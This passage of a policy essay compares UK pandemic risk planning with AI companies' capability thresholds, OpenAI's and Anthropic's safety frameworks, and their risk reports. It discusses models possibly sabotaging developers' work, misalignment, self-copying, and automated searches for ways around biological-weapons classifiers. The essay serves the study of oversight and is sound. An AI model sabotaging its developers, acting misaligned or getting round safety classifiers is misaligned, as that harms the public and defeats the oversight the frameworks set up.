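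This is a serious objection to writing many scenarios for every risk. The 2019 assessment had more than 130 risks, so five scenarios for each would have meant drafting, scoring and challenging over 650. The objection is much weaker for pandemics, which had been at the top of the list for well over a decade and needed only one more scenario to fill the gap. There is also a limit to relying on adaptation, because officials can only adapt capabilities that exist.

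Planners can limit the number of scenarios by adding one only when it would require different preparations. Walport, Whitty and other scientists told the Inquiry that pandemic planning should cover every route by which a disease can spread. The health department has since begun to organise its plans by route, starting with respiratory diseases, followed by those that spread orally, through blood or sex, by contact, and through carriers such as insects. Planners can see why each of these five routes needs a plan without estimating how likely a pandemic is to spread that way.

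The case against focusing on likelihood is harder to judge. Sir Oliver Letwin, a former minister responsible for resilience, told the Inquiry that this focus was a mistake because very unlikely events will still have huge impacts if they occur. Walport and his successor, Sir Patrick Vallance, agreed that it was a mistake, and Hallett accepted that likelihood should carry less weight. Letwin's argument is a good reason not to drop a severe risk merely because it is improbable, but a minister cannot use it to divide a limited budget among a dozen severe risks. The Academy concedes that likelihood is useful for natural hazards, and that it matters wherever the country could not expand its response quickly.

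The weight given to likelihood also seems a less direct cause of the coronavirus gap than the other faults. In Hallett's account, officials' expert advisers had declined to put a number on the chance of a coronavirus pandemic, and the department wrote a scenario for something much smaller. Officials had not estimated the chance and dismissed it as too low. Giving likelihood less weight would have helped mainly by making it acceptable to plan for a catastrophe whose probability nobody could quantify.

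### Knowing the worst case and waiting

*Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, the Inquiry's second report, published in November 2025, gives reason to doubt that a better scenario would have been enough. Hallett writes that the governments of the UK, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland all knew in early 2020 that, in the reasonable worst case, the virus would infect up to 80% of the population and kill a very large number of people. They still acted too late, and she calls February 2020 "a lost month". The UK government introduced advisory restrictions on 16 March and a mandatory lockdown on 23 March, and none of the four governments had planned for one.

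The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* attributes the delay partly to poor information. There was too little testing to show how far the virus had spread, the health department gave misleading assurances, and many people believed the country was well prepared. Civil Service World reported a further explanation from Lord Sedwill, who was then cabinet secretary, the country's most senior civil servant. He told the Inquiry that the government had concentrated too much on how likely the reasonable worst case was, and too little on what was likely to happen.

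Sedwill's evidence points to a gap in the reasonable worst-case method, which doesn't specify what signs officials would see as an emergency developed or how they should respond to them. Without that information, ministers given an alarming scenario will naturally ask how likely it is, and for a new virus the answer may remain uncertain until the best time to act has passed.

A *trigger* is a rule, set before an emergency begins, that links an observation to an action. For example, a plan might require the health department to start expanding testing within 48 hours if British hospitals find patients with a new virus who have had no contact with travellers. Ministers could overrule this requirement, but they would have to decide to do so, whereas in February 2020 they could wait.

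If infections double every four days, a government that delays by a week starts the same measures with more than three times as many infections. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry cites modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. That estimate needs some caution. The Inquiry's *Inquiry Module Reports* page records that the head of the statistics regulator wrote to the Inquiry in February 2026 about how it had presented modelling in the report.

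Triggers can also fail. By 13 March 2020 it was clear that the true number of cases was several times higher than earlier estimates, so a trigger based on confirmed cases would have gone off late. A sensitive trigger would also go off for minor outbreaks, so the first actions should be cheap and easy to reverse, with later triggers for measures as drastic as closing schools. The evidence shows that knowing the worst case was not enough to make ministers act in 2020, but nobody can prove that they would have followed a trigger.

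The government has since adopted something similar. In July 2025 the UK Government (2025) reported that it had written an internal plan for each catastrophic risk, with "indicative thresholds" for when the Cabinet Office should take over the response. Those thresholds settle who is in charge, which was one of the problems in 2020. They would do less to prevent another lost month unless the plans also commit the Cabinet Office to particular actions, which outsiders cannot check because the plans are internal.

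Ostler's register has the same gap. The company has a detailed scenario for a week-long national outage, but no agreed trigger for action. It could add a rule that staff who find a customer using the model to map a grid operator's control systems without permission must suspend the account and alert the authorities the same day. The rule would be just as useful whether the chance of the outage is 0.1% or 1.5%.

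### What the government has changed

In her third recommendation in 2024, Hallett said the UK's governments should move away from single reasonable worst-case scenarios. She asked them to assess a wider range of scenarios, to consider preventing emergencies as well as dealing with the consequences, and to analyse how risks combine. She also wanted the assessments to cover long-term risks, effects on vulnerable people, and what the country is able to do.

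In its response that January, the UK Government (2025) agreed that planning should not rest on a single scenario, and said its guidance already required departments to generate several when assessing impact. It promised to make these scenarios more prominent and to state the assumptions behind each assessment more clearly. It also promised to pilot the Academy's alternative, which considers preparedness instead of likelihood, by 2026. Work on the pilot had begun by July 2025.

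But the government also defended the reasonable worst case as the right benchmark for building general response capabilities, which could limit how much the extra scenarios achieve. If departments consider many versions of a pandemic when they write plans, but officials decide what to build using only one, the country could again have plans that mention a disease but no equipment or staff to deal with it. Officials were still using the benchmark in 2026, when they assessed 23 national response capabilities against planning assumptions drawn from reasonable worst-case scenarios.

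The pandemic entry itself has improved. Since 2022 the classified assessment has had more general pandemic and emerging-disease scenarios, and the Cabinet Office says its approach now covers all five routes of transmission. In the public register, Disease X has replaced influenza, although the assumed share of people who fall ill is the same as in 2014.

The method has changed less, and the 2026 register still sets out one reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk. The Cabinet Office is reviewing how it produces the underlying assessment, including whether to consider multiple scenarios, and plans to start applying the lessons in 2027. If it adopts multiple scenarios, it will have to decide how to plot them, because three versions of a pandemic would have three impacts and three likelihoods, and a single dot on the matrix could no longer represent the risk.

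## Setting a capability threshold and a response to it

A trigger in a pandemic plan is an event in the outside world, such as patients arriving in hospital with a new virus. An AI company can act earlier, because it can test a model before any customer uses it. Several companies have promised what they will do if tests reveal a dangerous ability. Such a promise is an *if-then commitment*: if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company delays releasing the model or stops developing it.

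Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. He thought it could appeal to people who disagree about when dangerous abilities will arrive. Someone who expects them next year would see the commitment as a way to bring in strong safeguards soon, while someone who doubts they will ever arrive would expect it to require little more than testing. They can agree on the commitment without agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe, although somebody still has to choose X, the capability that triggers it.

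### Finding the missing ability

Choosing a capability threshold starts with an account of how the harm would come about. Karnofsky's example is chemical and biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and very few of those want to. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser would give that expertise to anyone who could use the model. The test is therefore whether a model can give expert advice, because that is what most would-be attackers lack.

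Karnofsky makes the ability more precise by describing the person receiving the advice, who has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A model crosses the threshold if it would give this person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. So even this capability threshold contains a probability, the chance that someone who tries will succeed, which researchers can partly study in a laboratory. It does not include an estimate of how many people will try.

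OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria for the abilities that the company tracks most closely. OpenAI must be able to identify a causal path from the ability to harm, and to measure the ability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Finally, people must not have been able to cause it with the tools of 2021, so that OpenAI does not build safeguards around help that attackers already had. Requiring measurability can exclude abilities that are dangerous before anyone knows how to test for them. OpenAI puts some of these on a second list for further research.

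Suppose Ostler asks grid engineers what stops hackers from causing national outages today. The engineers think that many groups could break into a power company's office computers, but that few know enough about power systems to do much from there. Ostler therefore sets the threshold at a model that can guide competent hackers with no background in power systems to cause a widespread outage on a realistic simulated grid. If the engineers are wrong about what stops hackers, Ostler will be testing for the wrong ability.

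### Tests and a warning level

The most informative test would be an experiment in which researchers give some teams the model, give others only search engines and textbooks, and compare how many in each group succeed. Researchers can't run this experiment for weapons, so Karnofsky describes some substitutes. Volunteers can attempt harmless laboratory tasks that are about as difficult as the hardest steps. Before any model is good enough to be an adviser, a human expert can play that part, which shows where an adviser helps most. Giving the model an exam takes the fewest resources.

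An exam is mainly useful for ruling out danger. A model that cannot answer basic questions about a subject is unlikely to give good advice on it, but passing does not show that it can guide a novice through practical work. A company can therefore give every new model the exam and save the expensive tests for models that pass. OpenAI does something similar. It sets scores in advance for its automated tests, and its advisers can ask for laboratory studies or outside experts when they need more evidence.

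Tests may overestimate a model's capability if it has memorised the answers. The more dangerous error is to underestimate a model because the testers didn't elicit its full capability. OpenAI tries to avoid this by testing a version that almost never refuses, with the best software tools available. It still treats the result as a lower bound, since users may later find better ways to use the model.

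Because tests can miss an ability, and safeguards take time to build, a company needs a warning level below the threshold. Ostler tests its models every three months and would need six months to build the safeguards. In the worst case, a model passes the warning level the day after a test. The warning level should therefore be at least nine months of expected progress below the threshold, plus a margin for abilities the tests miss. Blocking releases at a very low warning level would be expensive, so when a model reaches Ostler's warning level, the company only starts the expensive tests and the work on safeguards.

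This calculation assumes fairly steady progress. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that tests over the previous few days had shown significant advances in Astra, an unreleased model. The night before, OpenAI had concluded that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached its highest cybersecurity threshold. With so little notice, a company that needs six months to build safeguards can only stop and wait until they are ready.

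### The safeguards and who decides

Attackers could get help from a model by using the company's service, or by stealing the model's *weights* (the numbers that training produces) and running a copy. With the weights, they can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. Karnofsky's commitment requires that a determined user reliably fail to get the advice and that a terrorist group be highly unlikely to obtain the weights.

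Both requirements describe a result and leave the company to choose the measures. A required result stays valid as attackers and defenders improve their techniques, but somebody has to check that the company has achieved it, usually a *red team* that tries to defeat the safeguards. An auditor can check a list of measures more easily, but a company could complete the list and still have a model that anyone can trick. Ostler writes down the result it wants and then the measures it currently believes will achieve it.

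OpenAI had not finished this step for its highest level, which it calls Critical. The 2025 framework required the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. When Astra came close to the Critical threshold in August 2026, OpenAI introduced stricter controls and paused the internal work on Astra that didn't meet them. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes a two-week pause in one type of training for its latest models, after the Astra results and a separate security incident, and promises to revise the framework. In *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, the company concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later with stronger protections. Those protections may have been good enough, but OpenAI was deciding what counted as good enough when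 a valuable model was nearly ready for release, and an if-then commitment is supposed to settle that question earlier.

The commitment also has to name who decides whether a model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, appoints the group's members and makes the final decision, and can decide without the group. The board can reverse the decision.

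The chief executive controls the staff and money needed to carry out the decision, which is a reason to let them make it, but they are also under the most pressure to release the model. Karnofsky doubts that voluntary commitments will stop companies from pursuing large commercial opportunities, and thinks the method will eventually need outside auditors and regulation. Ostler gives the decision to its head of safety, whom the chief executive can overrule only with the board's written agreement.

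Ostler must also decide what to do if a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Attackers could then get the same help elsewhere, so Ostler's restrictions would prevent less harm. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards in this situation if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and if it announces the change and remains more protective than the competitor. The first condition requires an estimate of risk, which the capability threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

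### Deciding by ability or by risk

A company could limit risk directly instead of limiting what a model can do without safeguards. A *risk threshold* might require that releasing a model raise the yearly chance of a national outage by no more than a set number of percentage points. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend using both kinds of threshold. A company should first decide how much risk is too much, then work out which abilities would create that much risk, and rely mainly on those abilities when deciding about a particular model.

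Koessler and colleagues start with risk because the public cares about harm, and a model's abilities only partly determine it. Harm also depends on the number of attackers, their willingness to use the model and the strength of society's defences. A limit on risk makes different dangers comparable, whereas a company that sets its cybersecurity and biology thresholds separately might accept ten times as much risk from one as from the other without noticing. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder to declare an estimate acceptable after seeing it, although, as they acknowledge, the company then has a reason to produce a low estimate.

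They would base their decisions mostly on a model's capabilities, which they consider much easier to measure than its risk. There are few past incidents from which to estimate the risk, and neither companies nor governments have all the information needed. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have the intelligence about attackers.

Suppose, for example, that Ostler decides its model may add at most 0.3 percentage points to the yearly chance of a national outage. In its register, the company estimated a 0.2–1% chance over two years of an outage that depended on its model, which is roughly 0.1–0.5% a year. The limit falls in the middle of that range, so Ostler can't tell from the estimate whether its model is already too dangerous.

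The claim that ability is easier to measure than the frequency of attacks holds up fairly well. OpenAI was unsure about Astra in early August, but further testing allowed it to reach a conclusion in less than four weeks. It could not have learned from any laboratory test how many groups would attack a power grid in the following year.

A risk estimate that is too unreliable to decide a release may also be too unreliable to set the threshold. Koessler and colleagues partly accept this objection. They want risk estimates to inform the threshold but not determine it, alongside expert judgement and principles of safe design, such as having more than one layer of protection. Setting the threshold early also helps, because the company makes the estimate before it has a particular model to sell, and outsiders have time to examine it. But an error in the estimate still produces an error in the threshold,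 and a simple calculation shows how large that error can be.

### From a limit on risk to a limit on ability

Suppose 20 groups of ordinary hackers try to cause a national outage each year. None has specialists in power systems, so each group has only a 0.01% chance of success without Ostler's model. The yearly risk is about 20 × 0.01%, or 0.2%. Ostler's limit allows the model to add 0.3 percentage points, for a total of 0.5%. That is 0.025% for each of the 20 groups, so the limit allows the model to multiply each group's chance of success by up to 2.5.

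More generally, let N be the number of groups, p each group's chance of success without the model, and L the limit on added risk. If the model multiplies each group's chance by m, the added risk is about Np(m − 1). Keeping this below L requires

m ≤ 1 + L/(Np).

The table keeps p at 0.01% and L at 0.3 percentage points, and changes only the number of groups.

| Groups trying each year | Yearly risk without the model | Highest permitted risk with it | Permitted rise in each group's chance |
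|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02% | 0.32% | 16-fold |
| 20 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2.5-fold |
| 200 | 2% | 2.3% | 1.15-fold |

With 200 groups, a model that made each group even 20% more likely to succeed would exceed the limit, whereas with two groups, Ostler could release a model that made each ten times as likely to succeed. A capability threshold of "2.5-fold" therefore includes an assumption about how often people try, though it doesn't state the number of groups. British officials judge an attacker's intent separately when they score an attack for the national register. Ostler has to make much the same judgement to set its threshold, and should write "assumes 20 groups a year" beside it. If the police later report 200, Ostler will know that the threshold is out of date, even if the model hasn't changed.

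Ostler can also work backwards from the limit to the number of groups. A model that doubles each group's chance stays within the limit as long as no more than 30 groups a year try. Government analysts may be able to say whether there are more than 30 groups, even if they don't know how many there are.

The calculation also assumes that the model doesn't attract new attackers. If groups that would otherwise have given up try because the model exists, and the number of attackers doubles to 40, the permitted rise falls from 2.5-fold to 1.25-fold. Researchers cannot detect this effect by giving volunteers a task, because the volunteers have already agreed to attempt it.

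#### Testing for a 2.5-fold rise

Ostler now has to find out whether its model raises a group's chance 2.5-fold. It cannot test this directly, because even with a perfect simulation, telling a 0.01% chance from a 0.025% chance would take about 120,000 attempts with the model and as many without it, at the usual 5% significance level and with the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

Ostler could break the attack into steps and test each one. Suppose a group must succeed at all five steps and has a 16% chance at each. Its overall chance is 0.16⁵, or about 0.01%. If the model raises the chance at each step to just 19%, the overall chance becomes 0.19⁵, or about 0.025%, so a small improvement at every step is enough to reach the threshold.

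Detecting a rise from 16% to 19% would still take about 2,500 attempts at each step with the model and another 2,500 without it. A smaller study, with 50 attempts in each group, would reliably detect only a rise to about 40% or more. A rise to 40% at all five steps would make the whole attack nearly 100 times as likely to succeed. Ostler could therefore run a respectable study, find no significant difference, and release a model far above its threshold.

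This is a good reason to require evidence that a model is below the threshold, instead of waiting for evidence that it is above. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes such a policy. The company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had. The drawback is that some harmless models get expensive safeguards, and users lose some of those models' benefits.

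#### Choosing the limit

Ostler also needs to justify its limit of 0.3 percentage points. Koessler and colleagues find that regulators usually decide how much risk is acceptable by looking at the risks people already take, by copying other industries, or, less often, by weighing costs against benefits. In the survey they cite, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Adopting even the loosest of these limits would make Ostler's 3,000 times stricter. With 20 groups, the model could then raise each group's chance of success by only 0.05%, which no test could detect. Ostler would have to keep the model from helping attackers at all, or argue that the model's benefits justify more risk than other industries may impose.

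The scope of the limit also matters. US regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards during a rocket launch, and later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. Ostler's 0.3-point limit covers one kind of disaster caused with the help of one company's model. If ten companies each added the permitted 0.3 points to the annual chance of a national outage, together they would raise it from 0.2% to 3.2%. Koessler and colleagues warn that it is unclear whether a company should count competitors' models as part of the existing risk. If it does, it can excuse its own recklessness by pointing to theirs.

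### How Google DeepMind and OpenAI word their thresholds

In 2024 Koessler and colleagues observed that AI companies seemed to consider mainly whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, rather than how likely it was to do so. They thought this could make thresholds too strict, because an ability may do little harm if attackers cannot access the model or if society's defences improve. The companies have since addressed likelihood more in their documents, though mostly outside the thresholds.

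Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels", which the first version in 2024 described as levels at which models "may pose severe risks". Under that wording, severe harm only has to be possible. In a later update, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it had sharpened the definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest measures, and that its assessments include an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. That decision would be hard to make without some view of how likely the harm is.

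In April 2026, Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" in some areas. According to the summary in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these call for a proportionate assessment and safeguards once a risk becomes significant but before a model reaches the critical level. They work much like Ostler's warning level, except that the company starts putting safeguards in place instead of only preparing them.

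OpenAI defines its thresholds almost entirely by what a model can do. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. In biology, a model reaches High, the lower of OpenAI's two levels, if it gives people with basic technical training "meaningful" help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, that enables them to create known threats. Neither definition mentions how likely an attack is, though OpenAI says the biology threshold matters because terrorist attacks would become significantly more likely and more frequent. One of OpenAI's criteria for tracking an ability is that severe harm is plausible, which means only that OpenAI can identify a path to it.

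The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how OpenAI meets its legal obligations, gives probability a larger role. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyber attacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control. It also considers probability when deciding whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable, but it doesn't publish a maximum acceptable probability.

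That document also suggests that OpenAI did not derive its thresholds from a numerical limit on risk. It covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, whereas the *Preparedness Framework* covers thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Attacks that kill 50 people should be easier to carry out than attacks that kill thousands, so one would expect a model to become dangerous by the first standard before the second. Yet the thresholds for High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity are worded almost identically in both documents. OpenAI may have made them strict enough to cover the smaller disasters as well, but outsiders cannot check this because neither document gives the number of attackers OpenAI expects or the added risk it would accept.

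## What happened when AI companies used capability thresholds

In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, became the first AI company to publish a *frontier safety framework*, a policy for finding and limiting catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy and keeps a public log of every revision, so the policy provides the longest record of a company trying to follow if-then commitments.

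### The original tiers

Anthropic's 2023 policy grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs. When a model's abilities passed a threshold, Anthropic had to move up to a stricter level, or pause development and release until it could. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to specify them once it knew more about the models that would need them.

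Within about a year Anthropic found parts of this unworkable. In a major revision in October 2024, it dropped a fixed sixfold buffer between its current models and a threshold, according to the log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It wrote that the science of testing was too immature to predict how large the buffer should be. Ostler's warning level has the same problem, because its nine-month margin is only as reliable as Ostler's forecast of progress.

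Anthropic also demoted a threshold for models that can copy themselves and keep running without human help. It had adopted the threshold thirteen months earlier as a stopgap while it learned more about the threats, and it now decided that the ability, at the level it had set, didn't call for ASL-3.

The same revision changed the burden of proof by requiring Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold, instead of relying on tests it had chosen in advance. A case that draws on all the evidence is less likely than a fixed test to miss a danger that nobody had thought of when the test was written. But it is easier to argue with, and somebody has to judge whether it is good enough.

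### Acting on a danger nobody had confirmed

Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under the new burden of proof. According to a summary of the announcement by Longterm Wiki, the company could no longer rule out that the model could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, though it had not concluded that the model could do so. The safeguards included *classifiers*, separate AI models that check users' requests and Claude's answers and block dangerous material.

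Anthropic's experience with the ASL-3 standard is the best evidence that a capability threshold can change what a company does. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to build increasingly accurate classifiers, and it found the whole standard feasible at a reasonable cost. It acted without a frequency estimate or proof that the danger was real.

In the same month, however, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued, reasonably enough, that the main danger was large numbers of people tricking the model into helping them, and that few employees could steal it anyway. But the company was revising a requirement just as it had to meet it. Similarly, OpenAI was still deciding what counted as adequate protection when Astra was nearly ready.

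The doubt about biology persisted, and by February 2026 Anthropic was describing a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high, and laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished.

### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

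On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. Holden Karnofsky led the work.

One reason was that ambiguity had undermined Anthropic's plan. The company had expected the crossing of a threshold to be a public event, after which it could show other companies and governments the evidence and urge them to act too. Saying "we can't rule it out" turned out to be enough to justify safeguards inside one company, but it was a weak argument for imposing them on everyone else.

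Anthropic's competitors were another reason. The total risk from AI depends on every company that builds powerful models, and most had made no promise as strict as Anthropic's. Anthropic argued that if it paused while they carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Some of the later safeguards might also be impossible for any single company to achieve. Anthropic cites the research institute RAND, which judged that security able to stop the most capable states from stealing a model is "currently not possible".

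According to Williams and Freund, a further reason was that the people deciding whether a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds had a strong incentive to find that it hadn't. Under the old policy, a company that found its model had crossed would face very expensive safeguards or a pause.

The cost of safeguards can affect whether a company declares that a model has crossed a threshold, even if nobody lies. Suppose Ostler's tests leave an even chance that its model has crossed the threshold for grid attacks. If the safeguards cost £5 million and take a week, the head of safety will probably declare a crossing. If they mean a year without sales, colleagues will ask for another round of tests, question how the graders scored the last one, and point out that the simulated grid is easier to attack than a real one. Each request may be reasonable, but nobody would have made it if the safeguards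 had been cheap.

The rule "If you can't rule it out, act" therefore works best when the burden of acting is manageable, as it was in May 2025. Anthropic's handling of automated research was less clear-cut. Its first threshold was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold. The company admitted that it was getting harder to rule this out with confidence, and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". In biology, it had treated a similar doubt as a reason to apply the safeguards.

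Anthropic still published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, which covered much of what crossing the threshold would have required. Two weeks later, the rewrite removed that threshold and kept only one that was harder to reach. This sequence shows why an outsider might want somebody other than the company to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, though it doesn't prove that the incentive distorted the February judgement, and Anthropic gave other reasons for the rewrite.

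Ostler could pay outside grid engineers to decide whether its model has crossed the threshold and to publish their answer. The board would still decide how to respond. The engineers would lose nothing by declaring a crossing, unless they hoped Ostler would hire them again. Ostler could also replace its single threshold with several smaller ones, each requiring a modest increase in safeguards, so that no single declaration would be ruinous.

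Anthropic mostly dealt with the incentive by reducing the burden of crossing a threshold, though some burden remains. Under version 3.4, a model that crosses the automated research threshold requires an outside review if Anthropic heavily redacts the public risk assessment. Crossing the threshold also requires a delay in some circumstances.

### The dropped promise to pause

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 for chemical and biological weapons, and to publish safety goals and regular risk assessments. Protection against theft by states is now only a recommendation for the industry.

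Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can already make such an argument, it will wait until it can too. Neither promise covers a close race with careless competitors, the case that worries most people. In April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence to make clear that it may still choose to pause in that case.

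Critics say this broke the one promise that gave the others force. An if-then commitment is meant to bind a company later, when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic changed the commitment before it reached that point. Williams and Freund report that many people had understood the pause as binding, and that Anthropic failed to correct them. But the old policy had an escape clause in a footnote, which at first covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, Anthropic widened the clause to cover any competitor that was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

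The criticism continued in November 2026, when more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners, signed a statement about the risks Anthropic was taking (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #86*, 2026). Hendrycks's organisation, the Center for AI Safety, led the effort. The organisers cited the dropped commitment among their complaints, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

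Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the change and ended with a more positive one. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have attracted far more scrutiny than acknowledging the risk in a published report and releasing the model anyway. They also worry that other companies will copy the retreat but not the new openness. But they doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer honesty about that to a promise it wouldn't keep. They argue that if the company had left the promise in place and relied on the escape clause, it would have had a reason to claim that its own models added little to the risk, even when they added a lot.

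Their argument is persuasive if the pause was never going to happen, which nobody can now test. Even then, admitting this doesn't make anyone safer, so the case for the new policy depends on what replaced the promise to pause. One replacement is a public list of safety goals. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic records that it met one of them in October 2026, nearly three months early. It had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons classifiers, and compared the results with those of the outside hackers it pays to do the same. This is an improvement, but Anthropic chose the goal, judged the result and can change the list.

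Anthropic has also slowed down when no promise required it to. In late November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and the model's alignment (how well its aims match what its developers intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage, in which Amodei says that no incident had prompted the delay. He also calls stopping AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable in the essay.

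The delay is evidence against the strongest version of the criticism, that a company without a binding promise will never slow down. But Anthropic decided on the higher standard shortly before applying it. Under an if-then commitment, outsiders would have known the standard beforehand and could have objected if the company resumed training without meeting it.

### Likelihood comes back in words

Anthropic's old policy matched abilities to safeguards. The new one still uses abilities as the trigger, but the recommended response is an argument about likelihood. For example, once a model can help novices make known chemical or biological weapons, its developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe with it. That argument requires some view of how likely they were to cause one before.

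Anthropic now publishes a *Risk Report* every three to six months. For each type of threat, the company must assess the risk that remains after its safeguards. It must then assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve the report.

Anthropic expressed its results in phrases. In February 2026, it rated the overall risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". It later rated the risk from another model as very low, but higher than for earlier models. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that the report raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's stated view of the risk therefore rose at least twice in six months. The first time, it kept "very low" and added a qualifier because "low" was too strong.

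Anthropic introduced Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk", but its Responsible Scaling Policy does not define any of these labels, including "low" and "very low", as a range of probability. A reader can tell that the misalignment risk went up, but not whether it went from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, or from 1% to 5%.

The August report's own argument shows how much room the words leave. Among the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) are that severe misalignment which affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and which nobody has noticed, is "very unlikely", and that the company is "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it exists. Suppose "very unlikely" means 5% and "somewhat likely" means 60%. The chance that such misalignment exists and that the safeguards would fail is then

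0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02, or 2%.

If the two phrases mean 1% and 80%, the risk is 0.01 × 0.20, or 0.2%. Both readings fit ordinary English, but one gives ten times as much risk as the other, and neither figure is Anthropic's.

Describing the risk in words is reasonable, because a figure such as "0.2%" would look more exact than the evidence allows, and the change from "very low" to "low" is useful news even without a number. But Anthropic also has to decide whether the benefits justify the risk, and it can hardly do that without a rough idea of the risk's size. Ostler writes a likelihood band beside each label and marks it as a judgement. Critics can then dispute the band, whereas they may not know whether they disagree with "low".

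According to the same blog post, Anthropic's August report also disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The post treats this as retroactively worsening the rating for known chemical and biological weapons. The disclosure didn't change what the models had been able to do during those months, but it showed that the safeguards had been weaker than Anthropic believed. An outsider who checked only whether a model had crossed the threshold and whether Anthropic had announced the matching safeguards would have missed the problem.

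The ratings also leave out some harms that might worry a risk manager. Anthropic's four thresholds concern known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned models, and automated research. None covers a cyber attack on a power grid, so Ostler could not copy them for its own row. In a commentary on the August report, *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found it odd to leave out cyber attacks, though he understood the argument that they may not be catastrophic enough on their own. Anthropic made that judgement about severity before it tested any model.

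### METR and the threshold for automated research

AI systems that can do AI research might improve so quickly that safeguards against every other danger fall behind. Anthropic has had more trouble defining a threshold for this capability than for any other.

| Policy in force | What would count as crossing |
|---|---|
| March 2025, lower threshold | A model can do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic |
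| March 2025, upper threshold | A model can dramatically speed up the growth of AI capabilities |
| February 2026 | A model can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| July 2026 | Models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research |

Anthropic measures progress in multiples, so doubling the speed squares the yearly improvement. In its example, computing power and better methods normally improve training ninefold in a year. At twice the speed, they would improve it 81-fold (9 × 9). In the July revision, Anthropic also specified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI sped up research while other things slowed it down, leaving overall progress steady.

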